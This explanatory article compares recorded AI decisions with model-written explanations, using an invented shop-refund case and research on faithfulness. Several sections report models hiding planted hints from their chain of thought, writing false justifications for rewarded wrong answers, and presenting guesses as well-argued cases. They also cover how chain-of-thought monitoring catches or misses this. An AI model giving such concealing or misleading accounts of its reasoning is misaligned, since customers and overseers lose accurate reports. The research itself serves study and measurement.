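# The recorded decision and the written explanation in AI systems: which is more reliable, and how products handle the difference

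## The record and the explanation of an AI decision

An AI system that makes decisions, such as whether to grant a refund or a loan, often produces both a record and an explanation. The record is a machine-readable statement of what the system decided or did, such as a label, a score, a database entry or a line in a log. The explanation is free text that gives the reasons to a customer, a clerk or an auditor. In many products a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) writes the explanation, and sometimes it fills in the record too. When the two disagree, someone has to decide which to trust.

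Take an invented case. A shop accepts returns for 30 days after purchase, and its software knows this rule as R7. A customer asks for a refund on a kettle. The system refuses and stores three values:

```
decision: deny
rule: R7
days_since_purchase: 41
```

It also emails the customer to say that the shop cannot refund the kettle because the 30-day window has passed and the customer had opened the item. The window has passed, but the claim about opening the item is made up. The kettle is still sealed, nobody at the shop noted anything about the packaging, and R7 does not mention packaging. The refusal is still right, but a customer who reads the email may well send back a photo of the sealed box and expect a refund.

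### How a model produces text, fields and tool calls

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text, which becomes the input for the next step. The email about the kettle was written this way, and no step requires anyone to look at the box. The shop also cannot inspect the model to find out why it wrote that phrase. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that a model performs billions of computations for each word it writes, and that its developers mostly do not understand them.

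Other software cannot do much with an email. A program that pays refunds needs each value in a known place, so developers give the model a schema, which specifies the fields the output must contain and the values they may take. The shop's schema might allow only "approve" or "deny" for the decision, only existing rule numbers for the rule, and a whole number for the days. The usual notation is JSON, a plain-text format for named values.

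A model can learn to follow schemas, though not perfectly. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that training alone brought a new model to 93% on the company's benchmark of complicated schemas. OpenAI considered this too low for developers to build on, so it added constrained decoding, which raised the score to 100%. The software turns the schema into a grammar, works out after every token which tokens could validly come next, and sets the probability of all the others to zero. In the shop's case, the model can only write "approve" or "deny" in the decision field.

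The shop gets output in a valid form, but the same announcement warns that the values can still be wrong. OpenAI's current documentation, *Structured outputs*, repeats the warning and adds that the model may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema. For example, if a customer complains about the music in the shop, the model may still fill in the refund schema with a number of days unless the developer has told it how to handle such messages. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists three exceptions to the guarantee of form: a safety refusal overrides the schema, an output that reaches the length limit breaks off, and a listed value can return with different capitalization and no error. Some services let a developer set a minimum and maximum for a number, but a range of 0 to 365 accepts both 14 and 41, so it would not catch one given in place of the other.

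Developers often add a free-text field to the schema, called something like "reason". Its content is an explanation, not a record, even though it sits next to the decision in the same JSON object. The order of the fields matters because the model writes them one after another. OpenAI's service follows the order of the schema. Anthropic's writes required fields before optional ones, so an optional "reason" comes after a required "decision" even if the developer listed it first. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) call the two orders "predict-then-explain" and "explain-then-predict" in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*. In predict-then-explain, the answer is already in the model's context when it writes its reasons.

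Some systems also let the model act through tool calls, which are structured requests for software to do something. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model outputs a tool's name and a set of arguments but never runs anything itself. Code carries out the operation and returns the result to the model, which may then make another call. A model that works through tools over several steps is an agent. The shop's agent might call a refund tool with an order number and an amount, and the shop's code would make the payment.

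That code can also keep a log, which NIST, the US standards institute, defines as a record of the events occurring within an organization's systems and networks. In a log line about a tool call, the tool and arguments are the model's choices, while code adds the time and result. If the model passes the wrong order number, the log will still be accurate, because it will show the order the shop refunded.

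### Four ways a record comes to exist

Nobody can tell where the three stored values in the kettle case came from using the values alone. There are four possible sources, which differ in who or what is responsible for the value.

The record may have been written by a rule engine, which is ordinary code that returns the same result every time for the same inputs. It subtracts the purchase date from today's date, gets 41 days, compares that with the limit of 30 and stores the denial with R7. The shop's programmers are responsible for the rule, and whoever entered the purchase date is responsible for the date. If a clerk mistyped it and the customer bought the kettle 14 days ago, the code will deny a valid claim and store the denial without reporting an error.

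A developer can also read the decision off the model's probabilities, before the model has written anything. In the method of *General Decision Models* (2026), the prompt lays out the case and the lettered options and stops just where the answer is due. The software then looks at the probabilities for the next token, keeps only those that belong to valid options, and takes the result as the decision. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) does this for yes-or-no questions:

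score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

If the model puts 0.3 on YES, 0.5 on NO and the rest on other words, the score is 0.375. The software guarantees that this number came out of the model at that point, but not that 37.5% of such customers are owed a refund. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026), which tried the method on radiology tasks, points out that nobody trained these probabilities to match real frequencies, and that a model may be biased toward certain letters or toward "yes". Many hosted services also restrict access to the probabilities.

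The third possibility is that the model filled in the field. The schema then guarantees the format, but the value depends only on the model. The model reads the customer's message and the order history and writes 41, but it could also have written 14. Scores can be produced this way too. One arm of *Scored vs. Generated Readouts* asks the model to state a likelihood from 0 to 100, so the model writes the number and the software doesn't measure it. In a database, a written score and a measured score look the same, since either can appear as 0.8 in a column headed "confidence".

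Finally, a search pattern, a person or a second model may have extracted the record from the model's prose. Errors in the prose carry over into the record, and extraction can add more. When Siegel and colleagues compared 62 models on question-answering and classification tasks, they counted every answer in an unexpected format as wrong, which put some of the smallest models below random guessing. They also dropped two families of models because their program had trouble parsing the answers, which one family kept putting in bold. Anthropic advises developers who are writing a search pattern to find a decision in text to use a tool call instead. That removes the extraction errors, but the model still fills in the field that records the decision.

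### Correct, consistent, faithful and plausible

An explanation is *correct* if what it states is true of the world or of the case being decided (a record can be correct in the same sense). It is *consistent* if it supports the recorded decision. It is *faithful* if it names what actually produced the decision, and *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. An explanation can have some of these properties without the others, as the kettle example shows. In each row below, the shop has refused the refund, code made the decision, and the email gives the sentence in that row as the reason.

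| Sentence in the email | Circumstances | Correct | Consistent | Faithful | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 30-day window has passed | The kettle is 41 days old and the code applied R7 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| You opened the item | The box is sealed | no | yes | no | yes, to anyone who has not seen the box |
| You opened the item | The box is open, but the code never checks boxes | yes | yes | no | yes |
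| The 30-day window has passed | A clerk mistyped the date; the kettle is 14 days old | no | yes | yes | until the customer finds the receipt |
| The item is unused and in its original box | True, and no rule refers to it | yes | no | no | no |
| Your order number ends in 7 | True, and a bug applies R7 to all such orders | yes | yes | yes | hardly |

The explanation that cites the open box, which the code never checked, is probably the hardest of these to catch, because every fact in it is true. It fits Oana-Maria Camburu's definition, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), under which an explanation can be a sound argument for the answer and still not describe how the model reached it.

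Plausibility is the easiest of the four to achieve and the weakest evidence of the others. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that is convincing, whether or not the model was correct or the explanation faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the example of a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people. Its output will tend to sound right but may not be faithful. Much the same is true of an email writer added to a rule engine.

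Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Nor does it help to show that users make better decisions with explanations than without. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to distrust the answers with highlighted commas, and their performance would improve, though the highlights contain nothing about how the model decided. (Whether an explanation helps its reader is a real quality, which Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists separately as utility.)

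The "faithful" column can contain a simple yes or no only because a rule engine made the decision, and anyone with access to the code can see that R7 reads one number. When a model decides, researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly. In one test, Siegel and colleagues insert a word into the input. If the model's answer changes and its explanation does not mention the word, the explanation has left out something that affected the answer. Passing such a test does not prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation of a complex model will be faithful in every case, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They would rather measure how faithful an explanation is.

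### What counts as evidence

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, discusses research that uses language models to predict human decisions and write down the reasons for them. Wang separates decision prediction, rationale generation and decision explanation, and sets out the evidence each requires. Accuracy on choices the model has not seen supports a claim of prediction. Ratings by readers or experts support a claim that the model writes good rationales. To claim that the model explains a decision, a researcher has to show that its account tracks whatever produced or shaped the choice, and that a system that only tells good stories about known outcomes would fail the same test.

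In Wang's example, a model predicts which gambles people take and writes rationales that mention loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The predictions may be accurate and the rationales good psychology, but the same choices might also fit a general dislike of risk, a comparison of expected values, or attention to the most striking outcome. A model given only the predicted choice could have written the same rationale from textbook knowledge. To support the explanation, the researcher would have to change what counts as a loss, or pick gambles on which the rival theories disagree, and see whether the explanation still holds.

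Wang treats faithfulness to a model's own computation as a separate question, but the same reasoning applies to the shop. The shop can check whether the denial is right by comparing it with the policy and the true purchase date, and whether the email is plausible by asking readers. Neither check shows whether the email gives the real reasons. For that, the shop has to change the facts the email cites and see whether the decision changes. When it resubmits the sealed kettle as a 20-day-old purchase, the system approves the refund, so the window mattered. The shop can't test the box with a 41-day-old order, because R7 refuses that order whether the box is sealed or open. It has to submit the 20-day-old order twice, once with a sealed box and once with an open one. If the system approves both, the box did not affect the decision.

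In the kettle example, all three recorded fields are right and one of the two stated reasons is wrong, but the case is made up, so it doesn't show which is more reliable in general. A real comparison needs many cases and has to account for differences between fields and reasons. If a field has two equally common values, blind guessing gets it right half the time, which isn't true of a written reason. A stated reason also makes two claims, that a fact is true and that it affected the decision, and a grader has to check both. The cleanest comparison uses a fact that appears in both places, such as the 41 in the field and the number of days in the email.

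The comparison also depends on whether code or a language model wrote the record. If code wrote it, the test compares code with a language model, but if the model wrote both the record and the explanation, the test compares two outputs of the same model. A result in one setting does not establish the result in the other. Once the source of the record is specified, the claim can be tested by counting how often recorded fields and statements in the explanation are right for the same cases.

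## Why a written explanation goes wrong more easily than a recorded field

If such a count finds more errors in the explanations than in the fields, there are several possible causes. The explanations may contain more that can be wrong, or the fields may be easier to guess. Developers may have trained the model more on answers than on reasons. The model may have no reliable way to report how it reached its answer, or the software may have chosen the decision in a separate step from generating the text. Several of these causes can operate at once, but each leads to different predictions.

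### More claims, more chances of error

Take a model that gets 95% of individual facts right, whether it writes them in a field or in a sentence. A single field is then right 95% of the time. An email with eight factual claims is right throughout only if all eight are, and if the errors are independent the chance of that is

0.95^8 ≈ 0.66

About a third of the emails contain an error, even though each claim in them is at least as reliable as the field. For a whole email to be as reliable as the field, each claim would have to be right 99.4% of the time.

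Real errors are rarely independent. If the model misreads the purchase date, several sentences may be wrong together, which concentrates the errors in fewer emails. The share of fully correct emails must lie between 60%, if no two errors ever fall in the same email, and 95%, if the eight claims are always right or wrong together.

If the number of claims were the only cause, short explanations would be fully right more often than long ones, and a single claim taken from an email would be as reliable as a single field. Records would suffer too: a record with three fields would be fully right 86% of the time, and one with eight fields would be fully right no more often than the email. If emails get the number of days wrong more often than the field does, there must be another cause. The number of claims also can't explain why an email leaves out what decided the case when every sentence in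 it is true.

### Guessing from a short menu

A field with a fixed list of values gives credit for guessing. Suppose a model knows the answer in a share k of cases and otherwise picks at random from m allowed values. Its accuracy is

k + (1 − k) / m

If a model can work out the right value 60% of the time (k = 0.6) and guesses evenly otherwise, it scores 80% on a field with two possible values and 70% on one with four. On a field that accepts any number of days from 0 to 365, it scores barely more than 60%. Guessing works even better when one value is much more common than the others. If a shop refuses four requests in five, a model that always writes "deny" is right 80% of the time without reading any of them.

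A guessed reason is usually less likely to be right than a guessed decision, because there are more reasons to choose from. But in a shop where nearly every refusal is about the 30-day window, a model that always cites the window will usually be right, even if it is guessing.

If guessing causes the gap, the gap should shrink as the list of possible values grows, and it should disappear once researchers correct for chance. Any gap that remains after the correction must have another cause.

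*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) examined the working behind answers to mathematics benchmark problems and found that a base model (one with no training beyond its initial training on text) often reached the correct answer by flawed reasoning. A grader that sees only the answer field, as in some training methods, would mark all of these answers correct.

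### Training that checks only the answer

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes reasoning and an answer, and a program checks the answer. If the answer is right, training makes the whole output more likely, including any bad steps in the reasoning. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) points out that a model can therefore keep earning rewards while systematically relying on incorrect intermediate steps.

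If this causes the gap, rewarding the reasoning as well should narrow it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tried this with two measures. For causal importance, they cut the reasoning off after each token, made the model answer, and compared the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full text. If the average difference is near zero, the model would have given the same answer without the reasoning. For sufficiency, they deleted the answer from the reasoning and asked a second model to work out the answer from the rest, once with the question and once without it. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if both attempts gave the same answer.

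Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 tasks, rewarding only the answer. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both measures ended low, a copy of the model trained to answer directly did about as well or better, so the reasoning had contributed little. When they added the two measures to the reward, both improved and accuracy held up. A small amount of training on good worked examples beforehand also helped.

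The repair is the best evidence for this cause, because when the researchers changed what the training checked, the text changed too. The experiment is still quite different from the case of the shop's email, since the models had at most 7 billion parameters and the text was reasoning written before an answer. Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is true, since a false step can influence an answer and lead another reader to the same one.

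However, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* argues that rewarding right answers also encourages correct reasoning, at least on the problems used in training, though it offers no guarantee for other problems. Much seems to depend on the starting model. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* warns that if that model is poor, correct steps may not lead to correct answers often enough for training to favor them.

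### No readout of the computation

When a rule engine refuses a refund, it can print the rule it applied. A language model has no comparable function, so it generates an explanation by predicting words, which may not match the computation that produced its answer.

The clearest illustration comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced parts of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. In Anthropic's account of the work, the model adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the total while another works out the last digit exactly, and together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which involves carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to learn to do arithmetic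 in its own way.

The school method does give 95, so the explanation is sound and convincing. But as far as the researchers could tell, the model did the sum another way. The researchers' method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and some of what it shows may be an artifact of the tools.

One of the model's explanations in the same research did hold up. When it worked out the square root of 0.64, its written steps included the square root of 64, and the researchers found that step inside the model. But when it wrote that it had calculated the cosine of a large number, they found no sign of a calculation. So explanations can be true despite the missing readout, though we should expect them to be good only where people's usual account of a task happens to match the model's method.

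If this explanation is right, a model should also be no better at describing itself than at describing other models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behavior with what they did on tests of, for example, sycophancy and reward hacking. The most advanced models' predictions about themselves were about as accurate when applied to smaller models. The predictions seem to reflect general knowledge of how AI assistants behave, which may even override the evidence in a particular case. The study concerned general tendencies, however, and a model might still have some access to the reasons for a single decision.

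### Hints that change the answer

Most of the evidence about single decisions comes from a test that goes back to *Language models don't always say what they think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). A researcher asks a model a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researcher checks whether its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, mentions the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) summarizes the original result as showing that cues such as the order of the answers influenced models' answers without appearing in their explanations.

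Anthropic repeated the test in April 2025 on models trained to reason at length. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers without mentioning the hints, which also fits the idea that models learn what training rewards.

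Those models are now old, but the effect persists in newer ones. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave each model 60 graduate-level science questions that it could already answer and hid a wrong answer in a block of data around the question. All eleven followed the hint more often than chance would explain. The researchers then took the share of questions on which a model followed the hint without mentioning it, and subtracted the share on which it chose that option with no hint present. The result ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. (The 2025 percentages count only cases where the model used the hint, so the two sets of figures don't show whether models have improved.)

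Dhoot and colleagues also ran the test on four successive training stages of one open model, OLMo-3. After training on worked examples, the model failed to mention the hint in 43% of the cases where it followed the hint, corrected for chance. This rose to 57% after developers trained it on pairs of better and worse responses. After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the rate was 51%, which was not a significant change. In this model, at least, rewards for correct answers did not make the omissions worse. In the raw transcripts from the earlier stage, the model often derived the right answer, noted that it conflicted with the hint, and wrote that it would go with the hint anyway. After the training on pairs, it tended to look for an argument that led to the hinted answer and present that argument as its own.

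Products give models plenty of incidental information, though they seldom plant answers in prompts. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open models with cues about a user's preferences, such as political leanings, drawn from emails, notes or browsing history. The researchers checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to adapt the answer to the preference, not just whether it mentioned the preference. All 15 models stated such a decision less often when the cue came back from a tool than when the same words were in the user's message, and also less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. When the researchers showed 11 of the models the cue alone and asked which side it pointed to, each was right more than 80% of the time, so misreading the cues can't explain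 most of the omissions.

Gema and colleagues tried telling models to name their sources, but this did not reliably fix the problem. The instruction narrowed the difference between how often models omitted cues in tool results and cues in user messages on seven models, and widened it on four. On four of the seven, most of the narrowing came from the models omitting cues in user messages more often, rather than mentioning cues in tool results more often.

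The hint tests show that a reader can't rely on a model's explanation to reveal what influenced the answer. They don't show that the record is correct when the explanation is wrong. In the test by Dhoot and colleagues, the hinted answer was wrong, so a model that followed it produced a wrong record as well as an explanation that hid the reason. Ratings can be affected too. Duzan and Stickland found that scores for medical urgency could shift when a patient mentioned that Mercury was in retrograde, and a database would store the shifted score like any other.

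### Is an omission unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025, appeared at ACL 2026), Zaman and Srivastava object that even this goes too far. A model's computation is spread over many parts that work at once, while a text is a single line of words, so any written account has to leave things out. A text that doesn't mention a hint may therefore just be incomplete, and the reasoning it does contain may still have produced the answer.

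They supported this with three kinds of test, mostly on small open models. In one, they replaced the reasoning with three dots in texts that the hint test had marked as unfaithful. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one setting, so the reasoning had mattered in those cases. A related method makes a model unlearn individual reasoning steps. For one model, at least half of the eligible texts contained at least one step that mattered by this test.

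They also sampled many responses to each question. If n responses followed the hint and c of them mentioned it, the chance of at least one mention among k responses is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, one model came close to 0.9 with 16 responses, though the other small models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, extra responses made little difference to the small models. Zaman and Srivastava take this contrast between hints as a sign that the measure is picking up incompleteness and not just luck.

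The last test separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written reasoning. The researchers removed the hint from the question but kept the reasoning that the model had written under its influence. If the hinted answer was still more probable than before, the reasoning must have carried part of the hint's effect. This happened with the professor's opinion in every combination of small model and dataset, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

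This is a good reply to the claim that unmentioned hints prove the reasoning plays no part in producing the answer, but it is less help to a person who has to rely on the explanation. If every response had the same 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of sixteen responses would mention it about 90% of the time, but a customer who receives a single email would see no mention 87% of the time. Reasoning that is influenced by a professor's hint but presents only other arguments also misleads the reader about why the model gave its answer. The evidence has a technical weakness too, because the judge model that decided whether a text mentioned the hint agreed poorly with human labels on the positive cases, with 36% precision and 31% recall. However, the researchers repeated the first two tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

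### Separate draws for the decision and the reason

Sometimes the record and the explanation disagree because the software selected them separately. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) simulated groups of agents that had to escalate or dismiss security alerts. Each agent was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, prompted to give an answer followed by one short sentence of reasoning.

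The software drew the action at random instead of taking it from the reply. It weighted the draw by the model's relative probabilities for the two actions, after slightly raising the probability of the more likely one. If the model gave dismissal a probability of 60%, for example, the software would raise it to 64% and record "escalate" the other 36% of the time, even if the written reply argued for dismissal.

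When agents could read one another's reasons, the randomly drawn action contradicted the model's reply in 27.2% of 92,874 decisions, compared with 3.3% of 51,482 when the reasons were hidden. The software discarded every contradictory reason. In the runs with visible reasons, it also asked the model for a new reason that fitted the drawn action. This worked for 11.0% of all decisions in those runs and left 16.2% with no reason. Magistrali and Shani call the replacements post hoc justifications, which is accurate because a random number had already settled the action.

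The 27.2% comes from one model and from a procedure that produces contradictions by design, most often when the two actions are about equally likely, so it doesn't measure how often language models contradict themselves. The difference between 27.2% and 3.3% doesn't show that visible reasons cause contradictions, because the researchers did not set up the two groups of decisions as a randomized comparison of that effect. A contradiction also doesn't show that the text was at fault. Most of the alerts had no officially correct response, and the record was a random draw, so the discarded sentence may have been the better guide to which action the model favored.

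Separate sampling still matters for any product that takes the decision from the model's probabilities and the explanation from a separate reply. If it causes the contradictions, they should be common in close cases and rare in clear ones, and they should mostly disappear when the software puts the recorded decision into the prompt before the model writes its reasons. If they don't, something else is wrong. This fix makes the explanation consistent with the decision but not necessarily faithful to how the model reached it, as the replacement reasons in the simulation show.

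### When the reasoning comes first

The text can also hold more information than the field when the model writes its reasoning first and needs it to reach the answer. Dhoot and colleagues tested this with hints that took some work to decode. One hint gave the answer as (X + D) mod 4, with the letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, and dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for option C. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues had argued in 2025, from tests on Google's Gemini models, that a model that can't do such a calculation internally has to write it out, where a reader can see it.

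For most of the eleven models, unmentioned use of the hint fell to about the level of chance. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed the harder hints often, but it almost always showed the calculation. GPT-5.5 fell from 38 points with simple hints, the highest figure of any model, to 5 with harder ones. Models may also be less inclined to follow a planted answer once they have spelled it out, which could explain part of the drop. The experiment can't separate the two causes.

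Most of the eleven models needed written steps to decode hints based on multiplying large numbers, but Opus 4.8 gained at most 12 points of accuracy from them. As models learn to do more internally, they will have less need to show their work. In these tests they often showed it even when they could have decoded the hint without writing, but they didn't have to. Requiring several steps also doesn't guarantee that a hint's influence will be detected. When Duzan and Stickland split an incidental fact into a chain that the model had to piece together, a monitoring model detected the fact's influence much more often, but in one setting it still missed about half the cases.

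There is more direct evidence that written reasoning can come before the decision. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) cut off the reasoning of three open models at various points and let them continue. The share of continuations that ended in the original answer typically first reached 90% when the cut came between 40% and 80% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the model and the version of the task. The answer was therefore not fixed at the start, though the paper notes that this result describes the written reasoning and does not establish how the models compute their answers. On some other tasks, by contrast, Yu and colleagues could cut the reasoning almost anywhere without changing the answer.

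In cases like these, the reasoning may contain rejected options, intermediate results and doubts that don't fit in an answer field. It may even be right when the recorded answer is wrong. An explanation written afterwards can lose the same information. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes open models that wrote in their reasoning that they were guessing, then gave the user a well-argued case for the option they had guessed. Such inconsistencies became more common when the researchers told the models to skip the reasoning or keep it short. A developer who stores only the chosen option and the final explanation cannot see that the model guessed.

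## How the gap is measured

Counting errors shows whether an explanation is correct, but researchers need other methods to find out whether it supports the decision or identifies what produced the decision. All of these methods can show a gap that isn't there, usually because the grader reads fields better than prose.

### The same fact in both places

Suppose the shop takes 200 old refund requests and checks the purchase dates against receipts. It has a model fill in a yes-or-no field for whether the 30-day window has passed, and write an email that states the same thing. It then grades both against the receipts, with these invented results:

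| | Email right | Email wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Field right | 150 | 30 |
| Field wrong | 10 | 10 |

The field is right in 180 cases (90%) and the email in 160 (80%). In 160 cases the two are right together or wrong together, and these cases don't help to decide which is more reliable. The test therefore uses only the 40 split cases. If field and email were equally reliable, each split case would be a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10, in either direction, would be

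p = 2 × [C(40, 30) + C(40, 31) + … + C(40, 40)] / 2^40 ≈ 0.002

where C(40, 30) is again the number of ways to choose 30 cases from 40. Statisticians know this as the exact form of McNemar's test. Luck is a poor explanation for a gap like this one, though its size is still uncertain: the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 16 percentage points.

The two percentages alone are not enough to calculate p. Scores of 90% and 80% could also come from 20 split cases that all favor the field (p ≈ 0.000002), or from 60 that favor it 40 to 20 (p ≈ 0.01), so a study should publish the number of split cases favoring each side as well as the scores.

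The shop also needs a rule for emails that never mention the window. A field has to contain something, but an email can leave the fact out. If the shop counts silence as an error, all 30 cases in the top right cell might be omissions, and not one of those emails would contain a false statement. It is better to count the two separately. (When the fact is something an agent did, a log can replace the receipts. When it is an input's effect on a score, a grader can check the direction, rank and size of the effect.)

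*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 60 medical cases written in a patient's words, asking how urgently the patient needed care. In one format the model replied with a single letter from A to D. In the other it replied in prose, and two judge models converted the prose to a letter. The letters fell within the accepted range 84.4% of the time and the prose 78.7%. By the first judge's grades, when only one of a model's two answers to a case was within range, it was the letter 68 times and the prose 22 times (p = 0.000001).

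That p-value is probably too small, because the test treats the 720 responses in each format as independent when they came from only 60 cases. The model also wrote a new response for each format, so the advice itself may have changed, not just the wording.

Much of the gap seems to have come from converting the prose to letters. In the four clear emergencies, the judges graded the prose as not urgent enough half the time, compared with 21% for the letters. But all the prose they graded this way advised being seen the same day, often with an instruction to go to the emergency department if, say, a glucose reading was high. The judges had to put this advice into one of four categories, and they chose "within 24 to 48 hours".

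The direction of the gap can also differ between models. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) tested small open models on the same 60 cases. Prose was 16.7 points more accurate than the letter for a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, and 10 points less accurate for one with 12 billion. Both differences had a p-value of 0.031. A researcher who tested only one of these models could have reported its result as a general finding.

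### Correcting for guesses

The usual correction for guessing subtracts the score that a guesser would earn and rescales the rest. For a field with m equally likely values,

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

A perfect field still scores 100%, and pure guessing scores 0%. The score for the shop's yes-or-no field falls from 90% to 80%. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* describes the same two steps for comparing tests on a public leaderboard of open models.

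*MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, applies the formula to each question separately because the number of options, m, varies. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns −1/(m − 1), so a wrong answer to a question with five options loses a quarter of a point. Schools use the same penalty in exams with negative marking.

The exam version also lets the test-taker abstain for zero points. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested this on 31 models and found that strong GPT-5 models rarely abstained, while Command-R+, an older open model, often did. The accuracy of a field that allows the value "unknown" will therefore depend partly on how readily the model uses that value.

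When one value is much more common than the others, 1/m is too low a baseline. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) includes a baseline that never reads the question and always picks the option that was most often correct in the training data. For the shop that refuses four requests in five, always writing "deny" sets this baseline at 80%. A decision field with 90% accuracy has then covered only half the distance from that baseline to perfection:

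(0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.50

The prose needs the same correction if it makes the same kind of claim. If the email also says only whether the window has passed, its score falls from 80% to 60%, and the gap grows from 10 points to 20. Suppose instead that the grader had checked the email's claim about the exact number of days since purchase. A guess at that number would almost never be right, so the email would keep its 80%. The field's corrected score is also 80%, so there would be no gap.

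A fair test compares one claim in the record with one claim in the written explanation. Comparing a single field with a whole email is unfair because the email contains more claims that can be wrong.

### Do the reasons support the decision?

An explanation can also fail by supporting a decision other than the recorded one, or no decision in particular. A researcher can test for this by removing the verdict from the text, showing the remaining reasons to a reader, and asking what the decision was. The share of correct inferences measures consistency. This share needs a correction for chance too, since a reader who guesses between approval and denial will often agree with the record. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) makes this correction for a set of agreement tests on models, because some tests have two possible answers and others have five, so their raw rates are not comparable.

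Zhao and Daumé, in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, use the model itself as the reader. The model judges whether a hotel or product review is truthful or deceptive. In their opening example, GPT-4 cites the positive language of one hotel review both as a reason to call it truthful and as a reason to call it deceptive. Either explanation looks reasonable alone, but a reason that fits both answers can't explain why the model chose one.

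Their measure is the weight of evidence, the change in the log-odds of the answer that the explanation brings about. Let q be the question with the review, a the model's answer, ¬a the opposite answer and e the explanation. By Bayes' rule,

P(a | q, e) = P(e | q, a) × P(a | q) / P(e | q)

and the same holds with ¬a in place of a. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(e | q) and leaves

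P(a | q, e) / P(¬a | q, e) = [P(e | q, a) / P(e | q, ¬a)] × [P(a | q) / P(¬a | q)]

The odds after reading the explanation are the odds before it, multiplied by a ratio. That ratio compares how likely the model is to write this explanation for its own answer with how likely it is to write it for the opposite answer. Taking logarithms gives

weight of evidence = log-odds with the explanation − log-odds without it

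Zhao and Daumé compute the right-hand side, which needs only the model's probabilities for "truthful" and "deceptive". The ratio itself would require the probability of the entire text, which is harder to estimate and depends on the text's length. (A language model's probabilities don't have to obey Bayes' rule from one prompt to the next, so the two calculations can give different results.)

If a model gives "truthful" a probability of 60% before the explanation and 90% after it, the odds rise from 1.5 to 9, a factor of 6. The explanation's score is the natural logarithm of that factor, about 1.8. Zhao and Daumé call an explanation consistent if it scores above 2 and inconsistent if below 0.

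Zhao and Daumé tested three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The share of inconsistent explanations was 61.7% for Yi-1.5, 75.4% for Llama-2 and 85.6% for Mistral, so the paper's abstract, which gives the share as more than 62%, roughly reports the result for the best model. The labels were much better. The models had first been trained on correct labels, which brought them to 93% or 94% on F1, a score that combines false alarms and misses. They usually classified reviews correctly, but most of their explanations lowered the models' confidence in the classification. This fits the idea that models learn what training checks, since that training used labels and no explanations.

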